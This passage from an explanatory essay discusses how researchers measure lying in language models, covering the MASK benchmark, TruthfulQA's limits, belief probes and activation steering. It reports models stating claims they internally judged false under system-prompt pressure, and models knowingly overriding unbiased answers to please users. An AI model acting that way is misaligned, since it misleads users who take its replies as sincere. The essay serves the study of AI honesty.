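A model that tells a user Sydney is the capital of Australia has lied if it otherwise consistently answers "Canberra" and says "Sydney" to make the user fail a quiz. If it consistently answers "Sydney", it has made an error but has not lied. On this definition, a model could also lie by saying something true, if it believed the statement was false and said it to mislead.

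In a confabulation, a model gives false reasons, but nobody has shown that it believed otherwise. When GPT-3.5 followed the black squares in its prompt and then gave other reasons for its answer, its explanation was unfaithful. The explanation would have been a lie only if the model had represented the squares as its reason and concealed this, and there is no evidence that it did.

GPT-4's false factorisation of 9,677 is harder to classify. The model rejected it when asked separately, so anyone who only compared the two answers would record a lie. But nothing in the prompt gave the model a motive to deceive, and it may have represented the claim as correct while writing it, as the models in Yang and Jia's experiments seemed to do. A contradiction between two conversations can therefore come from either a lie or a confabulation.

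### Why TruthfulQA does not measure honesty

TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, has a multiple-choice version that evaluators score using the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. In one scoring method, the model passes a question if it gives the true answer a higher probability than every false one. In another, its score is the share of probability it gives to true answers.

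Both methods compare the model's answer with the facts, not with what the model believes. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception will therefore fail, while one that knows the truth but would deny it at an employer's request will pass, because neither method puts it under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* notes that TruthfulQA scores fell at first as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and then rose in still larger models. Neither trend shows whether models became more willing to deceive.

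### How MASK supplies the belief

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private to detect models tuned to the public ones. Each example pairs a checkable proposition with a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask the model to write a press statement, for example, or to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. The researchers avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these could change the model's belief.

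Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, describes how the test determines what a model believes. The evaluator asks a direct question, such as whether there are living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo, three separate times without pressure. If the answers agree, the evaluator asks two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all five answers are consistent. For numerical propositions, the researchers use only the repeated direct question. In about a quarter of the private examples, the system prompt gives the model the relevant fact, so the evaluator skips the belief questions.

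Another language model then extracts the answer given in each reply, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the model's belief. The program records a lie if the two differ, but not if the model evades the question under pressure or has no consistent belief. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

In the original results, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%.

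The researchers also asked GPT-4o after its replies whether it had been truthful, using a question meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or clearly lying. This supports the verdicts, but less strongly than a person's confession would, because a model that rereads its reply and notices a falsehood may report having lied even if it represented the claim as correct while writing it.

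### How missing beliefs affect the score

MASK's honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. Suppose a model lies on 30 of 100 examples, is honest on 35, evades on 10 and has no consistent belief on 25. Its score is 70%. If the evaluator leaves out the examples with no consistent belief, the score is 1 − 30/75, or 60%. A model with no consistent beliefs would score 100% on the first measure, and the second would be undefined.

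Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A reader raised the same objection in an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*. The MASK team replied that an appendix gives a version of the score without the missing beliefs, but that this version drops different examples for different models, which might make comparisons unfair. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) avoids having to choose by publishing both scores for CWM, a programming model, which scored around 45%, compared with 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

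How MASK treats missing beliefs also complicates one of its best-known findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also answered the belief questions consistently more often, so more of their responses could be scored as lies. The negative correlation weakened under other versions of the score, and the researchers concluded only that honesty does not improve with scale. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later study based on MASK's method that reached a similar conclusion.

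### Recent scores and the problem of role-play

Scores have risen since then. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 72%, while the leading models score about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an earlier Anthropic report, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The trend is not uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it that way, it more often wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm". Reasoning can be unfaithful, but here it matches the answers the model gave without pressure, so an honest mistake is unlikely.

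Whether such a reply is a lie also depends on intent. MASK's designers built intent into the scenarios, so the benchmark does not check it in each reply. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified version that does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously, and knowingly, playing a role. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90%. These rates are not comparable with scores under the original rules. The change is reasonable when everyone recognises the fiction, but a user who cannot see the system prompt may take the role-play for a sincere answer, even when it is obvious to the grader that the model knows it is playing a role.

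Such details matter because companies have used the benchmark to make safety decisions. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and announced within about a week that it had released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that few people would use that model as a general assistant.

It is also unclear how far a MASK score predicts deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won as impostors in a hidden-role game and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the game's rules require impostors to deceive other players.

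### Can a letter probability count as a belief?

MASK's belief questions take several replies per example, while a letter probability takes one pass through the model. Whether the letter probability could replace those questions depends on what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein apply their four conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) to representations inside a model, because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. A letter probability is an output, but one can still ask how far it could meet each condition.

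Accuracy is the easiest criterion to meet. It requires a measure of belief to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, and the probabilities that good models assign to the answer letters are mostly right on those questions.

Coherence is harder to test because renormalising forces the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to 100% within one prompt. The test therefore needs separate prompts. If a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 90%, it should give "Paris is not the capital of France" about 10%. It also should not give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a higher probability than either claim alone. Swapping the order of the options is a simpler test, and models with a strong option-order bias fail it.

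Testing honesty uniformly requires a single method of reading a model's beliefs that works across subjects. An evaluator can read the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters in the same way for every subject, but these are a better guide to belief on recall questions than on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

A letter probability cannot by itself meet the use condition, which requires a belief to help determine what the model goes on to write. The software keeps only the letter it draws, so later tokens follow the same "A" whether its probability was 51% or 99%. The activations that produced the probability can still influence later tokens, so they might meet the condition. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by altering a candidate representation. If researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model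 then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

### Confidence and changes of mind

A letter's probability may indicate an internal state that has an effect, even if the probability itself has none. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether this probability predicts what a model does next. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, read the letter probabilities after "My answer is:", and rescaled them with a temperature of 3.3. A second prompt gave Gemma advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. This prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

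Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information. When the researchers planted an obviously wrong first answer to an easy question, the model usually corrected it, so it was not simply copying. The effect disappeared when they attributed the first answer to a different model.

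Yet Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by almost exactly the right amount. Suppose a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 3 to 3 × 3/7, or about 1.29, which is a confidence of 56%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model at about 27%, and it would switch. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma tended to switch unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

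An evaluator who records a belief before the criticism and a statement after it could mistake this overreaction for a lie. Gemma's confidence in its first answer had also fallen, so its new answer may have matched what it then believed. To distinguish a lie from a change in belief, the evaluator can ask again in a way that keeps the criticism but gives the model no reason to please the critic. Asking without the criticism in a new conversation is less informative, because the original answer should return in either case.

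The results also support using letter probabilities as a measure of belief. The more confident Gemma was in an answer, the less likely it was to change it, as expected if the probability reflected something like a belief. Sampling alone would produce part of this link, because a less probable letter is less likely to be drawn twice. The options also kept their letters in both prompts, so a preference for "a" would have carried over. But such a preference cannot be the whole explanation, because the same confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88.

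*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, turns this kind of link into a criterion. A model is "belief-consistent" if, on average, it does not defer to a challenge more often when it is more confident. The criterion does not depend on how often the model defers overall. A model that defers on 60% of its unsure answers and 20% of its confident ones meets it, while a model that defers on 10% of its unsure answers and 15% of its confident ones does not.

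A model's belief should also stay the same when irrelevant text is added to the prompt. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted. Lists drawn from well-known fiction generally led to fewer withdrawals than lists of newly invented names.

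These withdrawals suggest that the models had no stable beliefs about much of what they had accepted, but some of the instability may come from the answer letters. Dies and colleagues took the most probable letter as the model's judgement, and "true" was always option "a". Repeating the test with the options in other orders, or with free replies, would show how much the letters affected the results.

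### Consulting a copy that cannot see the pressure

MASK's neutral questions differ from its pressure prompts in many ways. A cleaner comparison would remove only the biasing information from the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" with and without the person's race and gender.

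Adding race and gender moved this gap by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, in either direction. A shift of 3.85 changes the odds by a factor of about 47. The researchers then told the models to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the person's race and gender. The average distance from the answers given without that information grew to 5.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. A model's account of how it would otherwise have answered is therefore a poor substitute for running it again without the information.

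Christian and Mazor next let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models did so in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen often left a "he" or "she" in the prompt that revealed the person's gender. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models mostly adopted it. In a parallel test where the biasing information was the user's opinion, supplying the blinded copy's answer greatly reduced sycophancy.

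In a minority of cases, the models overrode the blinded copy's answer in the user's favour, which Christian and Mazor interpret as knowing bias. These overrides rule out the explanation that the model could not work out what it would have said without the user's opinion. They do not prove that the model lied, because it may have reconsidered. The blinded answer is also an imperfect measure of what the model believes, since a strong preference for "yes" will persist when the model is blinded.

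### Two worked cases

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on whether a certain statement is true and gets these invented results:

| Measurement | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter for "true", in one option order | 97% | 97% |
| Average over both option orders | 60% | 96% |
| Free replies that answer "true" | 55 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Answer under pressure | "False" | "False" |

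An evaluator who reads only the first row and the last would conclude that both models believed the statement and lied about it.

For the first model, an average of 60% means that "true" got only 23% when the options changed places, so most of the original 97% came from the label or its position. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 76%, still far below 97%. The free replies are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 65%. The model answered "false" in 45 replies without any pressure, so one "false" under pressure is unremarkable.

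MASK would usually avoid this mistake. If each unpressured reply is an independent draw that comes out "true" 55% of the time, the three direct answers will agree in 0.55³ + 0.45³, or 26%, of attempts. If the answers to the two related questions are drawn in the same way, all five will agree in only 7%. In the other 93%, MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie. This protection depends on sampling, because at a temperature of zero the three direct answers would be identical even if the model gave "true" and "false" almost equal probability.

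The evaluator should also repeat the pressured prompt. If the first model answers "false" in about 45 of 100 pressured replies, the pressure has had no visible effect. If it answers "false" in 95, the pressure has clearly changed its answers, and the model is confidently asserting something on which it has no settled view. This assertion may well mislead a user and might count as sycophancy, but it does not contradict a belief.

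The charge of dishonesty is much stronger against the second model. Its answer hardly changes with the order of the options or the format of the reply. Suppose it also answers related questions in line with that answer, the pressured prompt contains no new evidence, and the user has every reason to take the reply at face value. Then error and indecision are no longer plausible explanations, and the charge stands. The exact probability does not matter. Even if chat tuning had inflated a well-founded 85% to 97%, the model would still have told the user the opposite of what it consistently answers elsewhere.

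### Could a probe supply the belief?

All these measures rely on what a model writes or is about to write. Researchers could instead try to read the belief from the model's activations with a probe. Probes can often predict an answer before the model has written any reasoning, so the activations do contain relevant information.

A probe that predicts a model's answer is unsuitable for detecting lies. Suppose a model believes a statement but is about to deny it. A probe trained to predict the model's answer should output "false", while a probe for belief should output "true". The two probes agree on ordinary questions, so high accuracy on those questions doesn't show which kind the researchers have built.

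Training on the truth instead of the model's answers does not fully solve the problem. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. It is easy to add negations, but harder to separate truth from other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A second method, which looks for representations that are logically consistent instead of accurate, was also fragile, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent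 as one of "this is true".

Interventions provide better evidence. Marks and Tegmark, in work discussed by Herrmann and Levinstein, changed a supposed truth direction in a model's activations and measured the effect on its "True" and "False" answers. If performance reliably gets worse, the model was probably using that direction. However, Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between closely related kinds of statement, which is some evidence against uniformity.

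*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by shifting the model's activations. The gains were largest for known facts and for facts given in the prompt. This shows that activations influence whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs, but the shift may have made the model less willing to follow a dishonest instruction without changing any representation of truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a plain instruction to be honest also raised the scores of two Llama 2 models, by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

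Anthropic has tried a more flexible method on Claude Mythos 5.1, in which a second system translates the model's activations into sentences. Some of the translations suggested that the model had treated a caveat as important but left it out of its reply. This method could reveal beliefs that nobody had thought to probe for. But the translations are themselves generated explanations, so they too can be plausible without being faithful.

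Researchers can check a truth probe only on questions whose answers they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes claims such as "humans have free will", the kind early sycophancy tests used. A probe that works on claims about cities and drugs would have to work equally well on philosophy to read a model's belief about free will, and researchers couldn't check whether it did without known answers.
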